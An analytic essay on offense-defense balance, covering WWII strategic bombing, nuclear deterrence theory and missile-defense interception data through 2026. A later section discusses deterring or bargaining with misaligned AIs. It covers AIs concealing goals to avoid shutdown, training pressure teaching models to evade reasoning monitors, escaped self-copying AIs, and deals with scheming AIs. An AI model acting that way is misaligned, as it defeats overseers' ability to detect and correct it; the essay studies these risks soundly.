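The Allied bombing of Germany in the Second World War is the best test of whether an attacker who only destroys still runs out of strength. For years, the bombers attacked a capable defender without holding any territory. The test is imperfect because Allied commanders wanted to prepare for an invasion, not to destroy Germany for its own sake.

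The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), which the Secretary of War set up, inspected several hundred German plants, cities and areas and questioned most of the surviving German leaders. Its summary report describes a bombing offensive that nearly failed several times. In 1940 the British tried bombing industrial targets by day but stopped because they were losing too many planes. They then tried to bomb oil and aircraft plants at night, but could not find them often enough, so they turned to whole cities. The Americans thought that heavily armed bombers in tight formation could bomb by day without fighter escorts.

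On August 17, 1943, the Americans sent 200 bombers to Schweinfurt, where about half of Germany's ball bearings came from, and lost 36. On October 14 they went back with 228 and lost 62, while another 138 came home damaged. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Black Thursday* has different figures for the second raid: 291 bombers set out, German defenders shot down 60, and another 17 crashed in England or were scrapped. On either count, the Americans lost about a quarter of the force.

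No air force can stand such losses for long. American bomber crews at that time could go home after 25 missions. If 5 percent of crews fail to return from each mission, the share that survives all 25 is 0.95^25, or about 28 percent. At 2 percent it is 60 percent. At the rate of the October raid, about 27 percent, fewer than one crew in 2,500 would finish. (The sum assumes that every mission is equally dangerous, which was not the case.)

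The Americans stopped sending bombers deep into Germany without escorts, and did not bomb Schweinfurt again for four months. This looks very much like a culminating point. They had gone beyond the reach of their fighters, much as an invader goes beyond the reach of his depots, and found they were too weak to continue. But the Germans could not follow up their success as the Russians did in 1812, because the surviving bombers were safe in England and the Americans could build more.

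The Germans used the four months to repair the damage. They gave one official unlimited priority for men and materials, spread the industry out, used other types of bearings where they could, and drew on large stocks. In September 1943, bearing production at Schweinfurt was down to 35 percent of its earlier level, but by the autumn of 1944 it had recovered completely. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks on the industry had any measurable effect on essential war production.

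Aircraft production recovered even faster. In the last week of February 1944 the Allies dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on German aircraft plants, yet the German air force accepted more planes in March than it had in January. In all of 1944 it reportedly accepted 39,807, compared with 15,596 in 1942, before the plants had been attacked. The Germans had plenty of room to raise output because much of their industry worked only one shift a day. Machine tools also proved very durable, even when the buildings around them collapsed.

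Output rose, but it might have risen faster without the bombing, so the Survey looked at ten bombed cities in detail. Until the autumn of 1944, production there usually fell moderately after a raid and largely recovered within a few weeks. Most factories stood on the edges of the cities, where few bombs fell.

### Winning first

The evidence so far supports the view that destruction exhausts the attacker, but the Survey concluded that Allied air power was decisive in the end and that the German economy was close to collapse by early 1945. The outcome changed because the attackers became able to come back as often as they needed to.

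In December 1943 the Americans began to receive the P-51, a fighter with enough range to accompany the bombers. In early 1944 commanders told the escorts to seek out German fighters instead of mainly guarding the bombers. American pilots claimed more than 1,100 German fighters in each of the first three months of that year, and by spring the German air force could no longer resist effectively.

The Allies then attacked oil. Production at Germany's synthetic fuel plants fell from 316,000 tons a month when the attacks began to 17,000 in September 1944. At Leuna, the largest plant, several thousand workers partly restored production about ten days after the first raid in May. The bombers returned on May 28, but by early July the plant was back at 75 percent of capacity. Over the following months the Allies kept bombing it whenever it recovered. They needed 22 attacks and 6,552 bomber flights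 over a year to hold Leuna to an average of 9 percent of its capacity. The Survey judged that no single attack permanently knocked out any indispensable industry.

To destroy German industry, the Allies thus had to bomb it faster than Germany could repair it, and they could not do that until they had beaten the German air force. Clausewitz thought the natural order in war was to destroy the enemy's forces first and then subdue his country, because the forces exist to protect the country. The bombers did not have to subdue Germany, but they still had to defeat the force protecting it before they could destroy its industry.

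Britain devoted 40 to 50 percent of its war production to its air forces, and the United States 35 percent. Together they lost more than 158,000 airmen and 40,000 aircraft in the European war. The Survey estimated that air attack killed at least 305,000 people in Germany, so the Allies lost roughly one airman for every two people their bombs killed there. This comparison is crude, because the airmen died in every kind of air operation and many raids targeted factories or railways. Still, it suggests that an attacker with 1943 weapons who only wanted to kill Germans would have suffered heavy losses.

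Against Japan, the attackers lost much less once they were close enough. They first had to capture the Mariana Islands to base their heavy bombers within range, so this destructive campaign depended on an earlier conquest. After that, the Japanese could do little to stop them. The Survey's report on the Pacific war estimates that nine months of air attack killed about 330,000 people, including the victims of the two atomic bombs. One raid destroyed 47 percent of Yokohama in less than an hour. Conventional bombing exhausts an attacker only if the defender can shoot down enough planes or repair the damage quickly enough.

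### Why bombed countries fought on

Some British and American air force officers had hoped that bombing alone would force Germany to surrender. After the British burned about a third of Hamburg's houses in the summer of 1943, Germany's armaments minister, Albert Speer, warned Hitler that more such attacks might end the war quickly. No later raid on a city shocked the Germans as much. The Survey found that the bombing badly damaged morale and that most Germans wanted the war to end, but they lived in a police state and mostly kept going to work.

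The political scientist Robert Pape studied more than thirty air campaigns to find out when bombing makes a government give in. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), he concludes that bombing works when it attacks the enemy's military strategy, so that enemy leaders expect to fail on the battlefield, and not when it attacks the country's people, economy or leaders. A later commentary with the same main title, Air University's *Bombing to Win*, explains how to score such cases. Surrender long before decisive defeat is a major success for the coercer, surrender shortly before it is a minor success, and surrender afterward is a failure. In a more recent article, Pape writes that punishing civilians is "rarely, if ever, effective."

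One objection is that Pape's method leaves out cases where punishment succeeded. *Does punishment work?* argues that studies of air power look at high-profile bombing campaigns, where punishment is likely to fail. If a government gives in to a threat, no campaign takes place and these studies don't count the success. Scholars of nuclear deterrence, by contrast, have always looked at how threats affect diplomacy. The objection is a serious problem for any claim that threatening civilians never works, but it doesn't change the finding that bombing them has seldom worked.

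Pape's work gives governments that want concessions a reason not to bomb civilians, but it hardly matters for an attacker who only wants destruction. His evidence concerns whether bombing changes the mind of the survivors' government, and such an attacker doesn't need it to. The bombing of Hamburg killed many people, which would have served this attacker's aim even though Germany fought on for almost two more years.

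### How much damage each weapon does

Losses wore down the bomber forces of 1943 because they had to attack so many times. Brodie's attacker did not have this problem, because he could lose nine atomic bombs out of ten and still succeed.

The Survey estimated that doing the damage of the Hiroshima bomb with ordinary weapons would have taken 220 B-29 bombers carrying 2,100 tons of bombs. Suppose defenders shoot down a share p of the attacking planes before they drop their bombs, and the attacker sends another plane for each one lost. He will lose an average of n × p/(1 − p) planes to make n successful deliveries.

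| Share shot down on the way in | Average planes lost to deliver 220 ordinary loads | Average planes lost to deliver one atomic bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 12 | 0.05 |
| 27 percent, as at Schweinfurt | 81 | 0.4 |
| 90 percent | 1,980 | 9 |

In the last column, the attacker loses an atomic bomb with each plane. But if the defenses were only as good as those at Schweinfurt, sending three planes with a bomb each would give the attacker about a 98 percent chance of getting at least one through, assuming each plane's chance didn't depend on what happened to the others. The table overstates the defenders' success at stopping bombs, because many of the bombers that went down over Germany had already dropped theirs.

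The V-2 suggests that a destructive attacker can run out of strength even when the defender cannot intercept its weapons. The Allies could not shoot the rocket down in flight, and it carried no crew. But each rocket carried only a ton of explosive and flew only once, so Germany would have needed a vast number to do what a bomber fleet did. Schelling remarked that the V-2 lacked "a punitive payload worth carrying."

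Exhaustion therefore limits destructive attackers whose weapons each do little harm, including those who fire large numbers of missiles and drones today. It limits attackers less as the damage per weapon rises. T. X. Hammes, a research fellow at the National Defense University in Washington, makes a similar exception in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again* (2021), which argues that defense is regaining its advantage on the battlefield. Hammes reasons that attackers have to move, which lets cheap sensors detect them, while defenders can stay hidden until they fire. But he says that attackers have to move only if they want to do more than carry out strike missions.

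How much damage is enough depends on the attacker's goal. The Survey estimated that one atomic bomb killed 60,000 to 70,000 people in Hiroshima, but it would have been a poor way to stop the city's war production. The big factories on the outskirts were almost undamaged, 94 percent of their workers were unhurt, and the Survey thought the factories could have been working almost normally within thirty days. Trains were running through the city again after two days. An attacker who wanted to shut down Japanese industry would have had to bomb it repeatedly, as the Allies did at Leuna, and one who wanted to kill everyone in the country would have needed far more bombs than the United States had.

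Defenders can also reduce the damage a weapon does. Nagasaki had tunnel shelters with room for about 100,000 people, but only about 400 were inside when the bomb exploded because the authorities did not sound the alarm properly. Except for some near the entrances, everyone in the shelters survived, even in tunnels almost directly below the explosion.

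## The view that retaliation takes over when the blow cannot be blocked

A government that can neither stop a weapon nor shelter its people from it can still threaten to retaliate. If the threat works, the attacker does not launch. The defender might then not be helpless even if all of Clausewitz's reasons for the strength of defense failed, because the attacker's fear of retaliation would protect the defender as distance and fortresses used to.

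### Denial and retaliation

Glenn Snyder (1961), in *Deterrence and Defense*, tried to bring together two ideas that writers on strategy had mostly kept apart. Deterrence persuades an enemy not to attack, while defense limits the harm he can do if he attacks anyway. In Snyder's terms, deterrence works on the enemy's intentions and defense on his capability. Yamashita starts from this distinction in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*.

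An army on the frontier could both deter an attack and repel one. According to Kirkus Reviews, Snyder's book describes how the same weapons once served both purposes, until the long-range bomber and then nuclear weapons changed this. An American missile aimed at Moscow might have deterred the Soviet Union from attacking Chicago, but it could not stop warheads already on their way there.

Snyder also distinguished deterrence by denial, which convinces the enemy that his attack would fail, from deterrence by retaliation, or what Snyder called punishment, which convinces him that he would lose more than he would gain. Snyder had territory in mind when he wrote about denial, but any defense that makes an attack fail can deter in the same way. He admitted that the line between the two is not absolutely sharp, since an army that holds its ground also kills many of its attackers.

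Schelling noticed that societies deal with most crime by threatening to retaliate with jail, although people could protect themselves with electric wires, masonry walls and armed guards. Jail can also confine people who would otherwise do harm, and it succeeds at that if many criminals are behind bars, but it succeeds as a threat if few have to go there. The threat is therefore hard to evaluate, because an empty jail might mean that it works or that nobody was planning a crime. Similarly, the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 might mean that the threat of retaliation works or that nobody was planning an attack.

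Retaliation also depends on the enemy's cooperation. Tami Davis Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, stresses that the target of a threat has to make a decision, so the outcome is up to him. A wall, by contrast, works without any decision by the people it keeps out.

### Why scholars call the same weapon offensive and defensive

Brodie thought the atomic bomb had made it impossible to defend cities. Yet some scholars think nuclear weapons help defenders more than any earlier weapon did. Stephen Van Evera's *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998) develops the political scientist Robert Jervis's theory, from twenty years earlier, that war is more likely when conquest is easy. In Van Evera's history, machine guns, barbed wire, trenches and railroads gave defenders an enormous advantage in the First World War, and tanks had improved attackers' chances by 1939. Thermonuclear weapons,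 he argues, then gave the advantage back to defenders and made it larger than ever.

Van Evera argues that to conquer a nuclear power, a conqueror needs a first-strike capability, the ability to hit it so hard that it cannot do unacceptable damage in return. The victim needs only a second-strike capability, the ability to do that much damage after absorbing an all-out attack. Nuclear weapons are small, light, cheap and immensely powerful, so it is much easier to keep a few of them safe than to find and destroy them all. He concludes that the great powers became practically unconquerable, and that even lesser powers could stand up to much stronger enemies.

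The two verdicts are compatible because they concern different kinds of attack. In a footnote, Van Evera defines offense as taking and holding territory, which leaves out attacks that seize nothing. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), published in the same issue of *International Security*, Glaser and Kaufmann also define the balance in terms of territory, as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take it to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A different goal needs a different ratio, because the forces needed to devastate a country may cost far less than those needed to conquer it.

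A 2026 essay from the blog The Course Correct, reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates such ratios with invented countries. Countryland wants half of mountainous Nationplace and must spend three times as much on the attack as Nationplace spends to stop it, a balance of 3:1 in the defender's favor. If Countryland tries to take the whole country, the ratio might fall to 1:1, because Nationplace has too few people to cover all its territory. Against Stateground, which has a long exposed coast, Countryland needs to spend only half as much as the defender, a balance of 1:2.

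These examples are all about land, but the method also works for destruction. Suppose Countryland only wants to wreck Nationplace's capital, and every million it spends on missiles would force Nationplace to spend five million on interceptors. The balance is then 1:5. The mountains that made invasion so expensive don't affect this result.

Whether a technology favors defense depends on the attacker's goal. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, use Glaser and Kaufmann's framework to argue that drones could help Taiwan by wearing down an invading force and complicating its logistics. They may well be right about an invasion, but their argument has little bearing on bombardment by an enemy who never lands. The amount of money spent also matters. Simple models in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* suggest that when both sides invest more in a ground invasion,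 the increase first favors the attacker and later the defender.

### Why a conqueror is easier to deter

Distinguishing conquest from destruction doesn't completely resolve the paradox. A missile in a silo cannot physically stop a tank or another missile, so it can prevent conquest or destruction only by making the attacker afraid of retaliation. That fear alone doesn't explain why the missile should protect a country better from conquest than from destruction.

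A formula that Yamashita takes from the political scientist Alexander George helps to answer this. Deterrence is likely to hold if the aggressor believes that

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B,

where p is the probability that the victim retaliates, C is what this costs the aggressor, R is the damage he expects to suffer, and B is what he gains by attacking. The left side is his expected loss and the right side his expected gain. The factor (1 − p) means that he gets the benefit only if the victim does not retaliate.

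That assumption is reasonable for a conqueror, because a province is worth little to a ruler whose own cities are burning, and he may not be able to hold it. But an attacker who wanted to kill people has already killed them by the time anyone retaliates. He keeps B whatever happens next, so deterring him requires p(C + R) > B. The table shows how likely retaliation must be in each case if the total loss, C + R, is 100.

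| Value of the attack to the attacker | Retaliation must be more likely than this to deter conquest | Retaliation must be more likely than this to deter destruction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 percent | 10 percent |
| 50 | 33 percent | 50 percent |
| 90 | 47 percent | 90 percent |
| 150 | 60 percent | Even certain retaliation is not enough |

When an attacker has little to gain, a small risk of nuclear retaliation deters him whether he wants conquest or destruction. The more he wants to succeed, the more his aim matters. Sufficiently likely retaliation still deters a fanatical conqueror, because it would take away what he is fanatical about, but no threat deters an attacker who values destruction more than everything he stands to lose.

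Leaders do not have numbers for any of the quantities in George's formula. The formula also treats the probability and severity of retaliation as separate, though Snyder thought they were linked. A defender is very likely to meet an attack with denial, but this does limited damage to the attacker. Nuclear retaliation would do terrible damage, and a government might hold back for that reason, especially if the enemy could strike again.

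### What retaliation requires

Retaliation works only if the victim can identify the attacker, still has weapons after the attack, can convince the attacker that it will use them, and can destroy something he cares about. A frontier army can stop an invader it can see without meeting any of these conditions.

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), Albert Wohlstetter called the nuclear balance precarious, because a country can retaliate only with the weapons that survive a surprise attack, and American bombers based close to the Soviet Union were easy to hit. Many people at the time assumed that deterrence followed automatically from both sides having the bomb. Wohlstetter thought deterrence in the 1960s would take "sustained intelligent effort and hard choices."

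Retaliation doesn't completely replace physical defense, because the defender still has to protect the forces that will strike back. Cover helps those forces far more than it helps a city, but that advantage may not last. Zachary Kallenborn writes in *Swords and Shields* that a technology that weakened the nuclear deterrent would have to count as favoring the offense, and he discusses networks of underwater sensors and unmanned vessels that might find every missile submarine at once. He doubts it would be so simple, since someone would have to process the data and then sink the submarines.

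It is hard to make a threat of retaliation believable, because retaliating does nothing for people who are already dead. Schelling pointed out that killing a hundred million people would not help stop a Soviet attack, particularly if they were killed after it. A government might therefore decide not to retaliate once it had been attacked, and an enemy who expected this would not fear the threat.

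Once the Soviet Union could strike American cities during the Cold War, Western Europeans doubted that the United States would risk them for Europe's sake. They also feared that the Americans would fight a nuclear war but keep it in Europe. The United States stationed troops near the border as a tripwire, which Snyder saw as a way for denial forces to make retaliation more credible. Yamashita also quotes Jervis on the stability-instability paradox, the idea that if neither side dares to start an all-out nuclear war, both may feel freer to fight smaller wars. An attacker who wants to do damage can likewise try to keep each attack too small to provoke a nuclear response.

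As with any coercion, the attacker must also have something to lose and expect to keep it if he holds back. Schelling calls the second condition the assurance that goes with a threat. Governments tend to forget it because it requires them to hold back too.

A defense can even remove a danger that was deterring the attacker. In the Course Correct essay, Stateground has a secret stockpile of a contagious biological weapon but is afraid to use it because the disease would spread back across the border. Countryland then builds impenetrable walls against its neighbors. The walls make an invasion much harder, but they also make it safe for Stateground to release the disease.

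### Suicidal, anonymous and accidental attacks

The White House wrote in its 2002 National Security Strategy that traditional deterrence would not work against terrorists who seek martyrdom and have no state to protect. In George's formula, R is close to zero for such attackers, unless retaliation can reach something else they value.

Deterrence can often work even when the attacker is willing to die. Most terrorist groups need leaders, money and somewhere to live, and the people who provide these usually want to survive. A government can threaten a state that shelters the group even if it can't frighten the bomber. Denial also still works on the bomber, because he would rather not die for nothing. But neither method offers much protection against a person who needs no organization and has many poorly guarded targets to choose from, like the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

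Anonymity weakens the threat in a different way, since the victim cannot retaliate against an attacker it can't identify. Take an attacker who values the destruction at 50 and would lose 100 if his victim retaliated. Retaliation deters him if he thinks it more than 50 percent likely. If the victim would certainly identify him and then strike back with 80 percent probability, he does not attack. If it has only an even chance of identifying him, the probability of retaliation drops to 40 percent and he attacks, even though retaliation would be just as severe.

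A victim under pressure to respond may also hit an innocent country by mistake, and a country that expects to be blamed whether or not it attacks has less reason not to attack. The victim can reduce this danger by waiting for good evidence, but only if its forces and government can survive long enough to wait.

A threat of retaliation does little to prevent accidents, because nobody chooses to have one. At most, it may persuade governments to be more careful with their weapons. The threat may also help cause an accidental war. A country that fears losing its missiles in a surprise attack has a reason to fire them as soon as it sees a warning, which may be false. An interceptor works just as well against a missile launched by mistake, and it has a better chance than usual because an accidental attack may consist of only a few missiles.

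### Could anyone deter a rogue AI?

Schelling illustrated his conditions with two cars at an intersection. A driver who insists on going first threatens a collision that would damage both cars. For the threat to work, the other driver must care about his car or his limbs, see the first car coming, and be in control of his own vehicle. Schelling adds that "the threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle," because it has no driver who could decide to give way.

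A rogue AI that does harm because of a malfunction would be like the empty car, and people would have to stop it physically. The harder case is an AI that pursues goals, makes plans and anticipates how others will respond.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence might make no sense against an uncontrolled AI, even when its attack cannot be blocked. Deterrence requires an adversary who perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes course to avoid punishment, and such an AI would probably not share those incentives. Once it can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy, economic sanctions, lawsuits and perhaps even military force may stop working.

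This argument claims both that the AI would not respond to threats and that people could not carry them out. The first claim fits poorly with the paper's description of the AI as self-preserving, because anything that tries to preserve itself has something to lose. The second is more convincing, because a threat to shut down one data center means little to an AI with copies in a hundred others if it needs only one copy to survive.

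An AI with goals might lose hardware, copies or future influence over events, and it could care about these without feeling anything. Alexa Pan, who studies dealmaking at Redwood Research, told Transformer for *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that inner experience doesn't matter as long as AIs respond to the incentives people offer. That seems right, since threatening a chess program's queen can usually make the program move it, even though the program feels no fear.

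There is little evidence yet that threats restrain AI systems in practice. *Deviant Machines* (2026) compares recorded incidents of AI misconduct with theories from criminology and finds nothing that corresponds to classical deterrence, in which an offender holds back because he expects a penalty. Some systems show signs of taking observation into account, but it is unclear whether this makes them behave better or worse. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was more candid when told that nobody was watching.

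*Deviant Machines* draws a closer parallel with offenders who respond to punishment by changing how they offend. Anthropic found that exposing a model's written reasoning to pressure from the grading process in several training runs substantially damaged people's ability to detect misconduct by reading that reasoning. If training penalties are the only sanction, they may teach a system to evade detection. The paper does not claim that human criminals and AI models evade sanctions for the same reason. Training also differs from a threat in Schelling's sense because it alters the system directly instead of leaving it a choice.

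The assurance that goes with a threat, that complying will avert the punishment, may be an even bigger problem. Developers would presumably shut down or retrain any model they caught plotting against them. If a misaligned AI expects this whether it confesses or gets caught, a threat of deletion gives it a reason to hide rather than confess. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that an AI that is weaker than humans and wants to preserve itself would rationally conceal its own goals and pretend to share theirs.

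### Paying instead of threatening

Some researchers therefore want to offer such an AI something better than deletion. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris propose paying misaligned AIs to reveal themselves and cooperate. The AI could show that it can reason covertly, stop sabotaging safety research, report security flaws, or explain the signals AIs use to collude. It would also agree not to try to take over the company that made it.

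*Making deals with early schemers* proposes deals with AIs that conspire against people but have no reasonable chance of taking over the world. Its summary on the Effective Altruism Forum acknowledges that AIs strong enough to take over would probably refuse such deals.

How much an AI would demand depends on its goals as well as its strength. Suppose it thinks it has a 5 percent chance of taking over and will lose everything if it fails. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it should refuse any offer worth less than 5 percent of all it could win, which is an absurd amount if it could win the world. But if a thousandth of those resources would give it 90 percent of the satisfaction of having everything, it should accept the thousandth unless it thinks its chance of taking over exceeds 90 percent. A reader commenting on *Making deals with early schemers* thought that the possibility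 of AIs with such limited wants makes an extremely strong case for offering deals, because so little would satisfy them.

The same reader suggested a way to make refusal less attractive to a weak AI, which might otherwise wait for a more powerful successor that shares its goals. If developers deliberately vary the data and the order in which they train successive models, those models are less likely to have the same goals, and the first one has less to gain by waiting.

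The AI might not believe the offer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that AIs are in a poor position to judge human promises, because people control so much of what AIs see. A model cannot easily tell a real offer from a test. If the AI in the example thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that people will keep their word, and that it gets nothing if they don't, the offer of a thousandth is worth 9 percent to it, which is still better than a 5 percent chance of taking over. The AI that values resources in proportion to their amount would now want half of everything. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, published on LessWrong, recommends deals that both sides can complete soon and verify, instead of long-term promises.

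People would also have trouble trusting an AI, since it could take the payment and go on scheming. Some of what it offers is easy to check, such as a security flaw that engineers can reproduce, but it is much harder to confirm that the AI has stopped secretly sabotaging things.

Bargaining also becomes harder as AI becomes stronger. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that deals between humans tend to work when neither party can be sure of winning a fight, and that sufficiently intelligent and autonomous AIs may leave no such balance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a security dilemma that might arise before that point, in which people fear that AI is gaining the upper hand and the AI expects them to shut it down. Both might then have reasons to strike first even though they would prefer to cooperate.

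The Course Correct essay shows how this can happen by multiplying two offense-defense balances. Countryland must spend 3 to attack for every 1 Nationplace spends on defense. But when Nationplace attacks, Countryland must spend 6 on defense for every 1 Nationplace spends. The product of 3:1 and 1:6 is 1:2, which favors offense. Countryland is bad at attacking but even worse at defending, so it would rather attack, and Nationplace is also better at attacking than at defending. The essay says people might feel the same pressure to attack in a confrontation with a misaligned autonomous system.

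Once an AI has escaped and is doing damage, a threat has to make it stop. Strategists call this compellence, and it is generally harder than deterrence. Biddle cites a review of five studies in which states' attempts to compel one another succeeded only about 35 percent of the time. Those governments knew whom they were threatening and where to find them, which may not be true with an escaped AI.

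Schelling's unmanned vehicle is thus a poor description of an AI with goals, which could give way. But for threats and deals to work, people would also need to be able to hurt the AI, and to be believed when they promised not to. Both look most promising while an AI depends on hardware that people control, and least promising against one that could keep its power and supply chains running without them. It would be unwise to rely on threats and deals for the most dangerous cases.

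### Questions that divide the three views

The three views differ partly because they concern different weapons. If a defender can stop enough of the incoming weapons, denial works and losses wear the attacker down, much as they did the bombers over Schweinfurt.

A pathogen or a self-copying program does most of its harm after it arrives. That could be worse for the defender than an explosion, because the damage grows without further effort by the attacker, but it also gives people time to act. Being able to contain the spread matters more than being able to prevent every release.

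Repair affects all three views. If an attacker has to keep coming back because people rebuild what he breaks, they get more chances to identify and punish him.

Whether the threat of retaliation deters an attacker also depends largely on what he will need afterward. An attacker who needs nothing may have little to fear. But one who will still need food, electricity, machines or other people cannot destroy everything, and his enemies can threaten what is left.

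## Whether missile defense can stop enough weapons

An attacker that no threat deters will fire, so the defender has to stop the weapons in flight. Leakage is the share of incoming weapons that get past a defense, and a rate that is tolerable in one war can be ruinous in another.

### The arithmetic of leakage

Suppose an attacker fires n weapons and the defender stops each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of stopping all n is p^n, so the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − p^n. On average, n × (1 − p) weapons get through.

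| Chance of stopping each weapon | Chance that at least one of 10 gets through | Chance that at least one of 100 gets through | Average number out of 100 that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 65 percent | over 99.9 percent | 10 |
| 95 percent | 40 percent | 99.4 percent | 5 |
| 99 percent | 10 percent | 63 percent | 1 |
| 99.9 percent | 1 percent | 9.5 percent | 0.1 |

Against a hundred weapons, a defense that stops 95 percent is excellent if the defender can tolerate five hits, but it is almost certain to fail if he cannot tolerate even one.

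A conqueror has to succeed at every step, while an attacker who wants destruction may need only one weapon to get through. If a conquest takes ten steps in a row, such as crossing a river, bringing up fuel and holding a town, and each has an 80 percent chance of success, the conqueror completes all ten with probability 0.8^10, or about 11 percent.

The contrast is somewhat overstated, because a conqueror who fails at a step can often try again. With two tries at each step, his chance of completing all ten rises to 66 percent. But every extra try uses up troops and time, which is how Clausewitz's attacker exhausts himself. A destructive attacker may also need more than one hit. If he needs at least 20 of his 100 weapons to arrive, and the defense stops each with 95 percent probability, his chance of success is less than one in a million.

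### When interceptors fail together

The formula assumes that each interception succeeds or fails independently of the others. In November 2017, Houthi forces in Yemen fired a missile at the airport in Riyadh. According to the American Physical Society's study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a Patriot battery fired five interceptors, and the warhead flew over all of them and exploded at the airport. If each interceptor had an independent 80 percent chance of hitting, all five would miss about once in 3,000 attempts. Either the true chance was much lower or the five missed for the same reason.

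A shared cause of failure can change the chance that any weapons get through without changing the average number that do. If a defense has a 95 percent chance of stopping all 100 weapons in an attack, and a 5 percent chance of stopping none because the attacker has found a flaw in it, an average of five weapons get through. The average is the same when each weapon independently has a 5 percent chance of getting through. But with the shared flaw, the chance that any get through is 5 percent instead of 99.4 percent, and if any do, all 100 do.

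Interceptions also stop being independent when the defender runs low on interceptors. Once none are left, p is zero for every later weapon, and an attacker can try to exhaust the supply by firing cheap weapons first.

### Iran's attacks from 2024 to 2026

Most of the recent evidence on defense against ballistic missiles comes from Iran's attacks. On April 13, 2024, after giving advance warning, Iran launched about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. The American Physical Society reports that all the drones and cruise missiles failed or were intercepted. About half the ballistic missiles reportedly malfunctioned, and Israel and its allies intercepted 60 to 80 percent of the rest. About ten warheads hit their targets, including two air bases, and did little damage.

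Iran's missiles were more reliable in the attack of October 2024, when only about 10 percent of them failed, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time*. So part of the success in April was due to unreliable Iranian missiles, which the defenders could not count on again.

In the twelve-day war of June 2025, Iran fired 574 ballistic missiles and 1,084 drones at Israel, by the count in JINSA's *Shielded by Fire* (2025). (JINSA is a Washington institute that promotes military cooperation between the United States and Israel.) Israel's defense ministry announced that it had intercepted 86 percent of the missiles, as FDD (2025), another Washington institute, reported. But JINSA (2025) estimated from Israeli military statements that the defenders tried to intercept only about 258, and counted 57 hits on populated areas. That suggests 201 interceptions,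 and a success rate that depends on what one divides by:

| Way of counting, June 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Interceptions out of all missiles fired | 35 percent |
| Interceptions out of missiles the defenders tried to intercept | 78 percent |
| Missiles that did not hit a populated area, out of all fired | 90 percent |

Many of the missiles the defenders ignored were presumably broken or heading for open ground. The 78 percent figure is the best measure of how well the interceptors worked, and the 90 percent figure is closer to what mattered to people in Israeli cities. Israel also reduced the number of missiles it had to intercept. The think tank FPRI (2025) describes how Israeli aircraft hit mobile launchers and the entrances to underground missile bases, trapping the missiles inside.

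In the first five days of the much larger war that began on February 28, 2026, Iran launched 735 ballistic missiles, 25 cruise missiles and 1,745 drones at Israel, Gulf states and American bases, according to Gulf News' *Iran's barrage was supposed to wreak havoc in Mideast*. By March 10, the United Arab Emirates said it had intercepted 99 percent of 393 missiles and 94 percent of 1,835 drones, which left about 110 drones not intercepted. Armstrong (2026), who cites these figures, calculated that Iranian missiles had killed about 4.1 people in Israel for every hundred that arrived, compared with 5.1 in 2025. In Kuwait, Bahrain and the Emirates together, the rate was about 0.6 deaths per hundred attacks.

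Governments have exaggerated such successes before. According to early reports in 1991, Patriot interceptors were hitting Iraq's Scud missiles, but a US House committee later found little evidence that they had hit more than a few. The United States has not confirmed the Gulf states' figures. Death tolls are harder to get wrong, though, and the low ones here suggest that these defenses worked well. Some missiles got through, damaging factories in Israel and badly damaging American bases. Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that such hits did not weaken American and allied operations.

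### What interceptors cost, and how fast they run out

An American THAAD interceptor, built to hit ballistic missiles near the top of the atmosphere, costs about $14 million, and an Israeli Arrow 3 about $2.5 million, according to an analyst quoted by JNS. JINSA prices three of Iran's short-range missiles at between $150,000 and $3.5 million each. JINSA's *Burn Rate* estimates that in the whole June 2025 war, Iran spent $1.1 billion to $6.6 billion on missiles and the defenders spent about $1.5 billion on interceptors. So it is not clear that the defenders spent more.

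An interceptor can be worth its price even if it costs more than the missile it destroys, because it may save something far more valuable, such as a hospital. Israel's defense ministry estimated that its interceptions prevented over $15 billion in property damage, about ten times what the interceptors cost.

Running out of interceptors is a more serious problem. American forces fired 100 to 150 THAAD interceptors in those twelve days, about a quarter of the stock. Ynetnews' *US used 25% of its THAAD interceptors to defend Israel against Iran* reports that the United States had made 11 the year before and expected 12 more in 2025. At that rate, replacing even 100 would take more than eight years.

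The 2026 war used up far more. CSIS estimated that American forces fired 1,060 to 1,430 of their 2,330 Patriots and 190 to 290 of about 360 THAADs in 39 days. *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026) repeats these estimates and adds that replacing the most depleted stocks should take three years or more. After fighting resumed in the summer, Park counted fewer than 1,000 Patriots but about 250 THAADs, which is hard to reconcile with the higher estimates of THAADs fired. Bahrain may have used up to 87 percent of its Patriots, according to a JINSA report that Fox News describes. Israel seems to have let some cluster warheads through to save its better interceptors. On November 10, 2026, Park still rated a few American stocks as critically short (*Munition Inventories*, 2026).

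In a long missile war, the defender rather than the attacker may reach a culminating point, depending on how quickly the attacker loses missiles and launchers.

Ukraine has faced this problem for years. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* compares the high interception rates in the Gulf with those Ukraine achieves when it has enough air defense systems, which it has often lacked. Since October 2022 Russia has repeatedly attacked Ukrainian cities, power stations and substations, causing long blackouts, and Ukrainian crews have kept repairing the grid. The contest resembles the one over the Leuna fuel plant in 1944, except that Russia has not won control of the air. If 500 drones attack in one night and the defenders stop 90 percent, 50 still get through. A country can repair that much damage once, but it may fall behind if such attacks come every week.

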